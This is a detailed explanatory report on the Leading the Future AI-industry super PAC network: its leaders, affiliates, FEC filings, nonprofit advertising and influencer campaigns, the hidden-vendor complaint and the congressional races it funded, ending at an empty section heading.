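# Zac Moffatt and the Leading the Future network: affiliated groups, advertising and state-level spending

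## Who runs the Leading the Future network, and how does money move through it?

Leading the Future is a US political organisation that spends money to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Leading the Future began work in August 2025 with an announced $100 million. Its main aim is a single national AI law that would override state AI laws (preemption). Two political consultants lead it, the Republican Zac Moffatt and the Democrat Josh Vlasto. By the November 2026 midterms, it headed a network of committees and one nonprofit. The groups in the network that buy the advertising all have other names.

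### Moffatt, Vlasto and their public case

When the group launched, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described Moffatt's and Vlasto's careers. Moffatt was digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and is chief executive of Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting and public relations firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Vlasto worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and former New York Governor Andrew Cuomo. He is also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

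Moffatt and Vlasto mostly speak through joint statements, which makes it hard to separate their views. At the launch they described "a vast force" that wanted to slow down AI, keep American workers from sharing in its benefits and "erect a patchwork of regulation". The last phrase refers to the standard industry complaint about state laws, that a company selling one product nationwide has to meet different rules in each state. Their other main argument concerns China. The group's mission statement commits it to opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and in January 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that leadership in AI would define economic growth, national security and America's place in the world economy.

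By the spring of 2026, the pair had begun to put jobs first in their message. They said they would judge candidates by their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI that creates American jobs" and protects users and families, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Moffatt used similar language when he spoke alone to Pack and Steinhauser (2026) for *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, saying the network backs "pro-innovation candidates who understand the need for a national regulatory framework". None of these statements specifies what the federal rules should require of an AI company.

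Critics of that omission argue that if Congress strikes down state laws and puts nothing strong in their place, there will be no effective rules at all. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. A recent case supports the critics. In 2025 both OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) supported a ten-year moratorium on new state AI regulation, which would have halted new state rules without creating federal ones. It passed the House but failed in the Senate after opposition from both parties. In April 2026 a group of advocacy organisations urged a number of Democratic candidates to refuse the network's support, citing harms to children, threats to jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies.

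### The legal forms

The network uses three kinds of organisation, and they differ mainly in what the public gets to see.

A super PAC regularly reports its donors, payments and cash on hand to the FEC. Most of its campaign work consists of independent expenditures, meaning money spent to urge a vote for or against a named candidate without coordinating with any candidate. One super PAC may fund another, and both must then report the transfer to the FEC.

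A 501(c)(4) nonprofit is a tax-exempt advocacy group that generally does not have to name its donors publicly. Political spending with hidden donors is called dark money. Such a group can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or attack the candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, if the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group has to disclose little more than the total it raised, in an annual return to the Internal Revenue Service.

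A state political committee registers under one state's law and reports to that state. A super PAC that gives it money must list the payment in its own FEC report, but the state's records cover what the committee does with the money.

### A structure taken from crypto

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) made the comparison the week the network launched, and it is credible because the two operations share a strategist in Vlasto and a major donor in Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the rules an industry wants, and spending freely on allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024, Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped defeat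 Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. A news article reposted by Representative Ted Lieu's House office puts Fairshake's 2024 total at $200 million and notes that a major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, later became law.

Leading the Future, the network's lead committee, collects nearly all the donations, and two other super PACs buy the advertising, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a project that tracks political money. Think Big spends on Democratic races, and American Mission spends on Republican ones. Leading the Future itself reported no independent expenditures in its first two reports. Using separate committees makes it easier to work with both parties, because a Democrat in a primary does not want help from a group that is also electing Republicans, and the reverse is true for a Republican.

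Three more groups belong to the network. Build American AI is the 501(c)(4) nonprofit and runs issue campaigns rather than election campaigns. American Mission Florida is a state political committee in Tallahassee. Building the Future is a super PAC that began advertising only in mid-October 2026, in favour of candidates who support data centres. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $2.51 million in independent expenditures by Building the Future as of 1 December, all of it for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) counted that race as the industry's largest general-election loss. Transformer also lists a committee called Race for the Future, which had raised and spent nothing by the end of March 2026.

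### One report, line by line

Leading the Future, the network's lead committee, filed its first report on 30 January. *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers 15 August to 31 December 2025 and gives the clearest view of how the network operates.

The money came from very few donors. On 22 August a16z Capital Management, a company of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million. The report also attributes half of that sum to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so adding up every line counts the $25 million twice. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000 on the same day. On 12 September Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These contributions total $50.1 million, and bank interest added about $211,000. The Brockmans gave as individuals, and OpenAI does not appear among the donors, although news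 reports often attach its name to the network.

Two backers named at the launch do not appear in this report because they donated directly to the affiliates. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission.

Leading the Future paid out about $11 million. It donated $500,000 to Build American AI on 9 October, then $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission on 15 December, an even split that reflects the network's two-party design. NOTUS reported that Build American AI had also received $5 million, but the filing lists $500,000. The filing is the better evidence because its itemised payments add up to its stated total.

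The remaining $539,000 paid for running the committee. About $386,000 went to Prusik Partners, a company in Henderson, Nevada, where Leading the Future also has its address, for management consulting, legal fees, travel and a website. Another $89,000 paid for polling. Prusik Partners received about $279,000 more in the first three months of 2026. Neither report lists a payment to Moffatt, Vlasto or Targeted Victory by name, so the filings don't show whether the super PAC pays the two men who lead it, or through whom.

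At the end of December Leading the Future had $39.3 million in the bank.

### The transfers of 2026

The second report, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March, lists one contribution, another $25 million from a16z Capital Management on 11 February, again divided between Andreessen and Horowitz. Two weeks later Leading the Future gave $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and on 4 March it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida. For the second quarter, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported transfers of $10 million to each of the two federal affiliates.

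| | Aug–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to Leading the Future | $50.1 million | $25 million | no large gift apparent |
| To Think Big | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| To American Mission | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| To Build American AI | $500,000 | – | – |
| To American Mission Florida | – | $3 million | – |
| Cash left at the end | $39.3 million | $51.1 million | $31.5 million |

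The entry for second-quarter contributions is inferred from cash balances. Leading the Future started April with $51.1 million, transferred $20 million and finished June with $31.5 million, which rules out a new donation on the scale of the earlier ones. Citation Needed's page, updated after mid-October, still lists the lead committee's total as $75.1 million. All of that except $100,000 from Perplexity came from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. The page's figure for the whole network, $80.8 million, is about $5 million too high because it seems to count the first transfer to Think Big twice, as Leading the Future's money and as Think Big's.

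By late October, Think Big had paid $21.3 million to one Delaware company, an arrangement that is part of the hidden-vendor complaint reported by Birnbaum (2026). The transfers through June and Conway's gift total only $20.5 million, so either the transfers continued after June or Think Big found another donor.

The last figure for the whole network before the election was $34 million in cash, based on its latest reports at the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Reports on the final weeks of the campaign came out on 3 December. The first coverage typically dealt with President Trump's much larger super PAC, as in Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). For this network, the new reports matter most for Building the Future, which had raised nothing by 30 September and then spent $2.51 million.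 Only reports for those weeks can show where that money came from.

### Why the announced totals are so much larger

The network announces much larger sums than it reports in its filings. In January 2026 it announced that its super PACs and nonprofit side had together raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and held $70 million in cash. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) totaled the filings at $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash. In April the announced total passed $140 million, while the lead committee's filed contributions were about $75 million. News outlets have often repeated the larger numbers as fact. Pack and Steinhauser, for instance, wrote that Leading the Future "raised more than $125 million in 2025".

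There are two obvious explanations, and they could both be true. Build American AI does not file with the FEC, so any money donors gave directly to it would count towards the announced total but not appear in federal campaign reports. The network may also count unpaid pledges, in which case a donor who pledged $50 million and paid half of it this year would add the full $50 million to the total.

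No filing breaks the announced figure down, so what follows is inference. If the nonprofit accounted for the whole gap, it would have raised about $74 million by December and kept about $20 million. A group only a few months old would then have spent some $54 million before the election year began, which is hard to believe. In the first quarter of 2026, the announced total rose by roughly $15 million, from $125 million to "more than $140 million", while a16z alone paid in $25 million. If the $125 million had all been cash in hand, the new total should have been at least $150 million. Most likely, the network had already counted some or all of a16z's second payment before it arrived.

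Around the group's launch, Moore wrote on 26 August 2025 that it had "amassed" $100 million, but the super PAC had taken in $25.1 million by that date.

In October 2026 Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. The network may have counted this gift in January, along with a16z's second $25 million. If so, subtracting both gifts and the $50.8 million in the filings from the $125 million total leaves about $24 million. That is close to the roughly $20 million in cash not accounted for in the filings, which suggests that a nonprofit had raised something over $20 million and spent little of it. However, a different mix of pledges could give a similar answer, and the date of Brockman's promise is uncertain. If the guess is right, $25 million of the announced total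 never arrived. Build American AI's annual tax return would settle much of this because it has to state how much the group raised, though it does not have to name the donors publicly.

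## What has Build American AI spent its money on?

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, has advertised in favour of a single federal AI law, run an online drive to sign up supporters and paid social media influencers. Since August 2026 it has also spent money defending data centres. The cost of each activity is mostly unknown, because nearly all the figures come from the group's own announcements.

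Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, advised Ajit Pai when Pai chaired the Federal Communications Commission. Leamer was also vice president of public affairs at Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026).

### Asking Congress for one law

The group launched in October 2025 to run issue ads aimed at Congress and the states. A person familiar with the plans said the group would spend eight figures on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Moffatt and Vlasto promised to promote what AI offers workers and to "expose and challenge the misinformation" of unnamed "ideological groups". They did not say which states would see the ads.

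The first big campaign, aimed at Congress, followed in November with an announced budget of $10 million. It was to include television, digital and social media ads and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week, according to a memo shared with CNBC, whose report appears in Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*. Leamer said there was "broad public demand for congressional action".

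President Trump had already called for "one Federal Standard" six days earlier, and Leamer posted a picture of himself at the White House that same day. Republicans in Congress hoped to put preemption into a must-pass spending bill, so the calls went to the people whose votes were still in doubt. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member whom the network had just named as its first electoral target, replied that he also wanted a federal standard but objected to stopping the states before Congress had produced one.

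It is not clear who paid for this campaign. CNBC attributed it to the super PAC, Leading the Future, but the payments in the super PAC's report for 2025, including $500,000 to Build American AI, could not have covered it. Either the nonprofit found other donors within weeks of its launch, or it had spent far less than $10 million by the end of 2025.

### Buying a list of supporters

In February 2026 Build American AI said it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates" and wanted a million by Memorial Day. The advocates sign petitions, write to Congress and call its offices, and the group says they do not give money. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) also reported a "multi million dollar advertising push" on cable, broadcast and digital platforms about AI's benefits for businesses and workers.

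The group built the list largely through advertising. The ads asked people to help the American industry "beat China" and to leave their contact details. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data published by Google and Meta to estimate that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on these ads by the start of March, for 10 to 12 million views. If every name came through the ads, each cost a little over a dollar.

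Some of the ads could be mistaken for calls for regulation. One said that "Congress must act now", but the letter the group drafted for supporters to send asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Someone who signed up because they wanted Congress to restrain AI companies would still count as an advocate.

Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival network Public First, called the list "vaporware". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and such a list can be useful even if few of the people on it care very much. Stand With Crypto, a group created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, graded candidates on their crypto policies and organised local chapters to contact Congress. This let the industry talk about the "crypto voter" rather than a few rich donors. Build American AI has its own candidate questionnaire, which may be the start of a similar scorecard, according to Transformer's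 *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Leamer responded by pointing out that Transformer and its staff have had funding from Open Philanthropy and other organisations that he regards as partisan on AI. That is a fair reason to be careful with Transformer's interpretations, but the figures for what the ads cost come from Google and Meta.

### Influencers

By May 2026 the network theorized that people who use AI more worry about it less. In its online poll of 1,000 registered voters, 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* cited this alongside a Gallup survey in which only 18% of Americans aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. The two polls asked different people different questions, so they do not contradict each other, but the Gallup result suggests why the group might want to reach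 young people on TikTok.

The journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed the influencer campaign in WIRED that month, after being offered a part in it. Marketing agencies were pitching deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, according to a passage from Lorenz's article quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter hostile to the network. A staff member of SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans.

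IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarised WIRED's account of a two-phase influencer campaign. In the first phase, creators praised American AI in ordinary lifestyle posts, such as those about family routines or productivity tips. One stood in front of an American flag and explained how AI helped her day to day. The second phase was about China, with suggested scripts on the risks to jobs, data privacy and national security that creators could deliver while cooking or looking after their children. Some turned the work down because they did not want to put political messages into lifestyle videos.

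Some of the posts were labeled as ads, but they did not always make clear that a political group was paying for them. OpenAI told WIRED that it had given Build American AI no funding or other support. Lorenz also reported that the agency said it answered directly to Vlasto, which would mean that one of the super PAC's two leaders was supervising the nonprofit's campaign.

The $5,000 is an offer price and cannot be turned into a total without knowing how many creators accepted.

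### Fake reporters and anonymous accounts

Two other episodes that spring involved contractors. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston), from the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes an email in which one "Michael Chen" asked the advocacy organisation Encode to comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen was a bot, and its site had published AI-generated articles attacking the industry's critics. Johnston found links to Targeted Victory and concluded that the super PAC Leading the Future "appears to be funding" the site. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

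Lorenz and Johnston then connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to disagree about the dangers of AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI. "John Doomer" pretended to be one of those people and posted violent material, including a picture of an assault rifle. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Build American AI admitted in June that an outside vendor was behind multiple anonymous accounts.

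In both cases, the network said a vendor did it. That may be true, but it is hard to check because a nonprofit does not have to publish its contracts or itemise its payments as a super PAC does.

### Positions on state bills

Build American AI took its clearest position on a single state bill when it endorsed Illinois SB 315, an AI safety bill. It did so after the legislature had passed the bill and shortly after OpenAI had endorsed it. Leading the Future similarly came to support New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety protocols from the largest AI companies, after spending millions against the bill's sponsor, Bores. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both bills. Transformer attributes these positions to a disagreement between the Leading the Future network's two main sources of money, with OpenAI accepting some state laws as models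 for a federal one and Andreessen Horowitz still opposing them.

The endorsement did not change the advertising much. An August 2026 ad said, "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt."

### Data centres

On 31 August Build American AI announced a campaign to defend data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The campaign would pay for advertising, grassroots organising, research, press work and public education, and would expand as state legislatures drafted bills for their 2027 sessions, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. Axios' account of the announcement mentions no specific bills.

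The group was founded to take AI policy away from the states, but it was now campaigning in them because the federal government has little to do with permits for data centres. Governors and legislators were also under pressure from voters. In an Annenberg survey quoted in Axios' *Let data reign* (2026), 61% of Americans and 54% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community.

An NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on ads mentioning data centres. The two parties spent almost equal amounts and made much the same complaints about tax breaks and electricity bills. About $32 million of the total went on races for governor.

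Moore explained that each of the three states had an active dispute as well as industry money at stake. In Kansas, a possible moratorium on construction came up in both parties' primaries for governor. Ohio had a close Senate race in which Democrats were calling the Republican Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and Amazon, Google and Meta all have projects there. In Wisconsin, the issue came up throughout the governor's race, and OpenAI plans a $15 billion site at Port Washington.

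Build American AI offered Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, is a Democrat who favours data centres, and Georgia gives them tax exemptions. Texas is an odd choice because Governor Greg Abbott had recently paused new grid approvals pending an audit and demanded that companies pay for their own infrastructure. The group still said Abbott had struck the right balance by making companies pay for what they consume. In doing so, it conceded the critics' main point about bills, but this is probably the industry's most defensible position when most voters do not want data centres at all.

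The group's advertising was less conciliatory. For a critical newsletter article, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, Ecarma (2026) reviewed the group's posts and its ads in Meta's public library. In many of the ads, the group asked people to sign a letter to Congress demanding a "comprehensive national AI plan" with investment in the electricity grid and chipmaking. Some ads used flags and the race with China, while others promised "a more inclusive economy" over stock photographs of young Black professionals. In its posts, the group said that data centre jobs "are not temporary" and that "China-aligned networks" had helped to stall $23.6 billion of projects. Ecarma countered that most of the direct jobs are temporary construction work, that even a large site has fewer than 200 permanent staff, and that the report behind the China claim is dubious.

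A new super PAC, Building the Future, launched alongside the campaign and was meant to support state and federal candidates who shared the group's agenda and oppose those who did not. At the launch, the group said it was focusing on issues and not yet on particular races.

### Announced budgets and confirmed spending

| Campaign | Budget or price given | Spending confirmed by ad libraries |
|---|---|---|
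| Launch advertising, October 2025 to spring 2026 | eight figures | – |
| National AI law, November 2025 | $10 million | – |
| Supporter list, to early March 2026 | – | $500,000–600,000 |
| Cable, broadcast and digital ads, February 2026 | "multi million dollar" | – |
| Influencers, spring 2026 | $5,000 per video offered | – |
| Data centres, from August 2026 | millions of dollars | – |

The amounts in the middle column may overlap, so adding them up could count the same money twice. The $10 million campaign alone would fulfil the eight-figure promise, and the February ads may belong to the same budget. The $50 million is the cash Build American AI said it had when it announced the data centre campaign, although some coverage mistakenly treated it as the campaign's cost. Axios reported in May that the nonprofit and Leading the Future together planned to spend $140 million on the midterms,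 but it did not say how much each would spend.

The group may still have spent money where the last column has gaps. Television stations keep public files on ads about national political issues, but someone has to collect them station by station. An agency's fees to influencers would not normally appear in those files or in an ad library, because nobody is buying airtime or ad space.

### Where the $50 million came from

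Leading the Future cannot have supplied all of the $50 million. Its known transfers in the first half of 2026 all went to other affiliates. Even if it had given Build American AI everything left in its account at the end of June, the nonprofit would have needed at least $18 million from other sources.

The network's own announcements suggest that Build American AI received large direct gifts. In January, the network claimed roughly $20 million in cash that did not appear in public filings. Even if all of it belonged to Build American AI, the nonprofit must have taken in about $30 million more by the end of August, plus whatever it spent in those eight months. No public filing confirms the $20 million or the $50 million, so this estimate depends on the group's word.

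If the group uses the calendar year, its tax return (Form 990) covering August 2026 is not due until May 2027, and an extension could delay it until November 2027.

Leamer is the only person from inside the group who has described its funders. On 3 May he told Transformer by text message that four separate entities funded him and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who "run LTF which funds my crew". A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor Greg and Anna Brockman had donated to Build American AI.

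Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans and their gifts to the super PAC. That would reconcile his messages with the denials but would not explain the $50 million, because so little of the super PAC's reported money went to his group.

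## Which congressional races did the network target, and how did its candidates do?

Super PACs have to report what they spend for or against a federal candidate, so the network's election work is much easier to measure than its nonprofit's campaigns. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in 243 independent expenditures across 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The other 22%, about $8.2 million, was spent opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores of New York, while the network spent nothing against Republicans.

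The network divided its money almost evenly between the two parties' races. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) puts spending by Think Big, the Democratic affiliate, at $18.79 million as of 1 December. Spending on Republicans came to $18.8 million, of which American Mission paid $16.3 million and Building the Future the rest. But Think Big spent more than two-fifths of its money attacking Bores, so Republicans got far more help. Think Big supported 16 Democrats, most of them sitting House members, with between $288,000 and $1.43 million each.

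The network did not always make independent expenditures for the candidates it endorsed. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned spending tracker with data to 22 June, lists five House Democrats whom Leading the Future said in April it would back. Only one, Yvette Clarke of New York, appears among the candidates Think Big spent money on. The other four may have had help from Build American AI, whose issue ads do not count as independent expenditures.

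The table shows the two races where the network spent by far the most, and six others that give an idea of the range. The amounts for Georgia, Texas, Kentucky and North Carolina cover only the primaries.

| Race | Committee | Side | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th District | Think Big | against Alex Bores (D) | $8.2 million | Bores lost the primary |
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission, Building the Future | for Darline Graham (R) | $5.2 million | lost the general election |
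| Utah, 1st District | Think Big | for Ben McAdams (D) | $1.1 million | won the nomination |
| New York, 15th District | Think Big | for Ritchie Torres (D) | $1.1 million | re-elected |
| Georgia, 1st District | American Mission | for Jim Kingston (R) | $960,000 | won the primary |
| Texas, 10th District | American Mission | for Chris Gober (R) | $748,000 | won the primary |
| Kentucky, Senate | American Mission | for Andy Barr (R) | $676,000 | won the primary |
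| North Carolina, 1st District | American Mission | for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | won the primary, lost the general election |

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing severe harm from their models and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025, and Think Big began spending against him on 10 December, according to Transformer's list of filings. It had spent $2.4 million by late March. Its final total was $8.16 million, about half of which it spent in June before the primary on the 23rd.

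Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, started spending for Bores in February but overtook Think Big only in the final week. Published totals for Public First's side differ. As of the day before the vote, the unsigned tracker listed $10.8 million from Jobs and Democracy. Sledge later counted $21.3 million from both networks together, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Stan, writing after the November election, put Public First's total at about $15 million. Some smaller groups also helped Bores. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists $285,000 on 18 June alone from Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

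Bores, who wrote an AI safety law, finished second to Micah Lasher. The network had kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

The network's reaction to Bores's loss was muted. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would go on backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A critic quoted in the same article took this as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible for the loss, and said the backlash had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", according to Bot Mutiny.

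The backlash theory is plausible, because an attack from AI billionaires is useful to a candidate in a Democratic primary. But it leaves out the $13 million to $15 million that Public First spent promoting Bores. No one can separate the effect of the backlash from that of the advertising using the vote alone.

### Darline Graham and South Carolina

The network's most expensive attempt to elect a candidate was in South Carolina, where its candidate entered after the race had begun. Senator Lindsey Graham won the Republican primary in June, with $374,286 in support from American Mission by Citation Needed's count. After Graham died, Governor Henry McMaster, urged by President Trump, appointed Graham's sister Darline to serve out the term. The party held a special primary to choose a new nominee for November, which drew $4.7 million in ad spending in under a month, according to AdImpact, which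 tracks political advertising.

Darline Graham had Trump's endorsement but still faced Representative Ralph Norman in a runoff. Trump's super PAC spent about $827,000 for her on the last day of that campaign, according to the Associated Press' *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham*. American Mission supported her in the runoff and the general election, and Building the Future added its $2.5 million in the last weeks.

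She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending on her rose as the counts were updated. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported nearly $4.1 million on 4 November for the runoff and general election. Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and Citation Needed, which White runs, now lists $5.2 million. The last two figures differ by about what American Mission had spent on Lindsey Graham, so the highest count may include his share, but late filings would explain the difference equally well.

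The nickname suggests that the network's support became a liability, and Stan notes that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. But Graham might well have lost even without the AI industry's money, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. They also won Senate races in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, where there was little or no AI money.

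### Texas, Georgia, Kentucky and Illinois

Republican primaries went much better for the network. In Texas, American Mission concentrated on open seats and backed four candidates who all became nominees.

Its money probably mattered most to Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission accounted for nearly half of the ad spending on his behalf in the primary. Jessica Steinmann won her primary in the 8th District with $511,000 of support. Jace Yarbrough received about $130,000 and won his nomination when the runner-up dropped out of the runoff.

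In the 19th District, American Mission stayed out of the first round, in which Tom Sell took 40% of the vote, more than double any rival's share. It then spent $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff. He won by 66% to 34%, but he had been the clear favourite before the network spent anything.

Similarly, in Kentucky, Barr, whom Trump had endorsed, beat Daniel Cameron by 64% to 28% for the Senate nomination, and $676,000 is unlikely to explain that margin. Kingston and Houston Gaines both won outright in Georgia on the same day in May. Gaines, who ran in the 10th District and was also endorsed by Trump, had about $262,000 in support from American Mission.

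In Illinois, Think Big spent $1.43 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.14 million on Melissa Bean, both former members of Congress. Leading the Future listed the state among its early victories, but Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, judged that the AI and crypto industries had "mostly lost" there. Both can be true because most of the $20 million came from crypto. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that crypto groups spent $12.8 million unsuccessfully opposing Juliana Stratton for the Senate and La Shawn Ford for the House.

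### What the ads talked about

The ads mostly avoided the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports an analysis by the investigative group Bellingcat of more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates. One ad from Think Big told voters in Utah that they could trust McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both ads, and neither mentioned AI.

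Television ads for Gober and Steinmann made only vague references to technology. Gober's mentioned technology investment in Texas that would "defeat China", and Steinmann's said she would "promote and advance American innovation", alongside supporting the police and making life more affordable. The Texas Tribune connects this vagueness to polls showing that most voters are sceptical of AI and don't want data centres near them.

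Public First did much the same in Texas, where its Republican arm's ads for Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm's ads for Colin Allred took opposite positions on Trump and didn't mention AI. Leaving out AI is less awkward for Public First because its position on AI is the more popular one, but the ads gave voters no more information about why the group was spending money on these races.

The ads' silence about preemption makes the results harder to interpret. If Gober's voters heard that he was a Trump conservative and nothing about preemption, his victory is very weak evidence of what they think of it. Whatever they think, the network gets a sympathetic member of Congress. It also chose Torres, Val Hoyle of Oregon and Rob Menendez of New Jersey, who had each said that AI needs regulating, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*. Vlasto praised them as part of a coalition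 for a "strong and smart national regulatory framework".

The rival networks sometimes backed the same candidate. American Mission and Public First's Republican arm both spent money supporting Kevin Hern, the strong favourite in Oklahoma's Senate primary.

### The complaint about hidden vendors

The filings show which candidates the money was for but contain much less information about who produced the ads. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission.

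The Campaign Legal Center's complaint (2026) states that Think Big had paid 96.8% of its disbursements, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and that American Mission had paid 94.4%, about $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website. Lantern had no other visible client, and Summit Ridge had only one, American Mission Florida. Yet the two super PACs reported buying an unusually wide range of services from them, including polling, television ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting.

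Federal law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year and to give the date, amount and purpose of each payment. A committee that hires an advertising firm does not normally have to list the firm's subcontractors. The FEC set out this exception in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. It relied on the fact that the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients.

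The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test, so the super PACs should have named the businesses that did the work. In one of the precedents, the FEC penalised Louis "Woody" Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate, after he paid a phone-bank company through his media firm to hide his campaign's association with it. The company had links to the white supremacist David Duke.

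Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests as a motive that established consultants may not want to be publicly linked to the AI industry. They also usually work for one party, whose politicians might punish them for joining a bipartisan operation.

The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Two companies with no public presence, formed on the same day for affiliated clients, do not look like ordinary advertising firms. But the complaint does not establish who owns them or which subcontractors they paid.

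The law is also less settled than the complaint implies. In a 2022 case about MAGA PAC, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint. They argued that a committee has to name subcontractors only when the company it pays is a mere conduit for the money. The Campaign Legal Center says this reading is wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court. If the FEC applied the commissioners' reading here, a company's dependence on one super PAC would not be enough to prove a violation. The FEC would need evidence that Lantern and Summit Ridge did little except pass the money on.

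The FEC keeps its handling of a complaint confidential until it closes the case, and at the end of October Bot Mutiny still described the matter as an allegation. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions for Sledge's article, which reported that more than $30 million had gone through the Delaware companies. The complaint did not change the practice. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 21 August, lists Lantern as the recipient of $315,803 for mail and television ads supporting Daniel Koh in Massachusetts.

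### Safe seats, contested seats and the win rate

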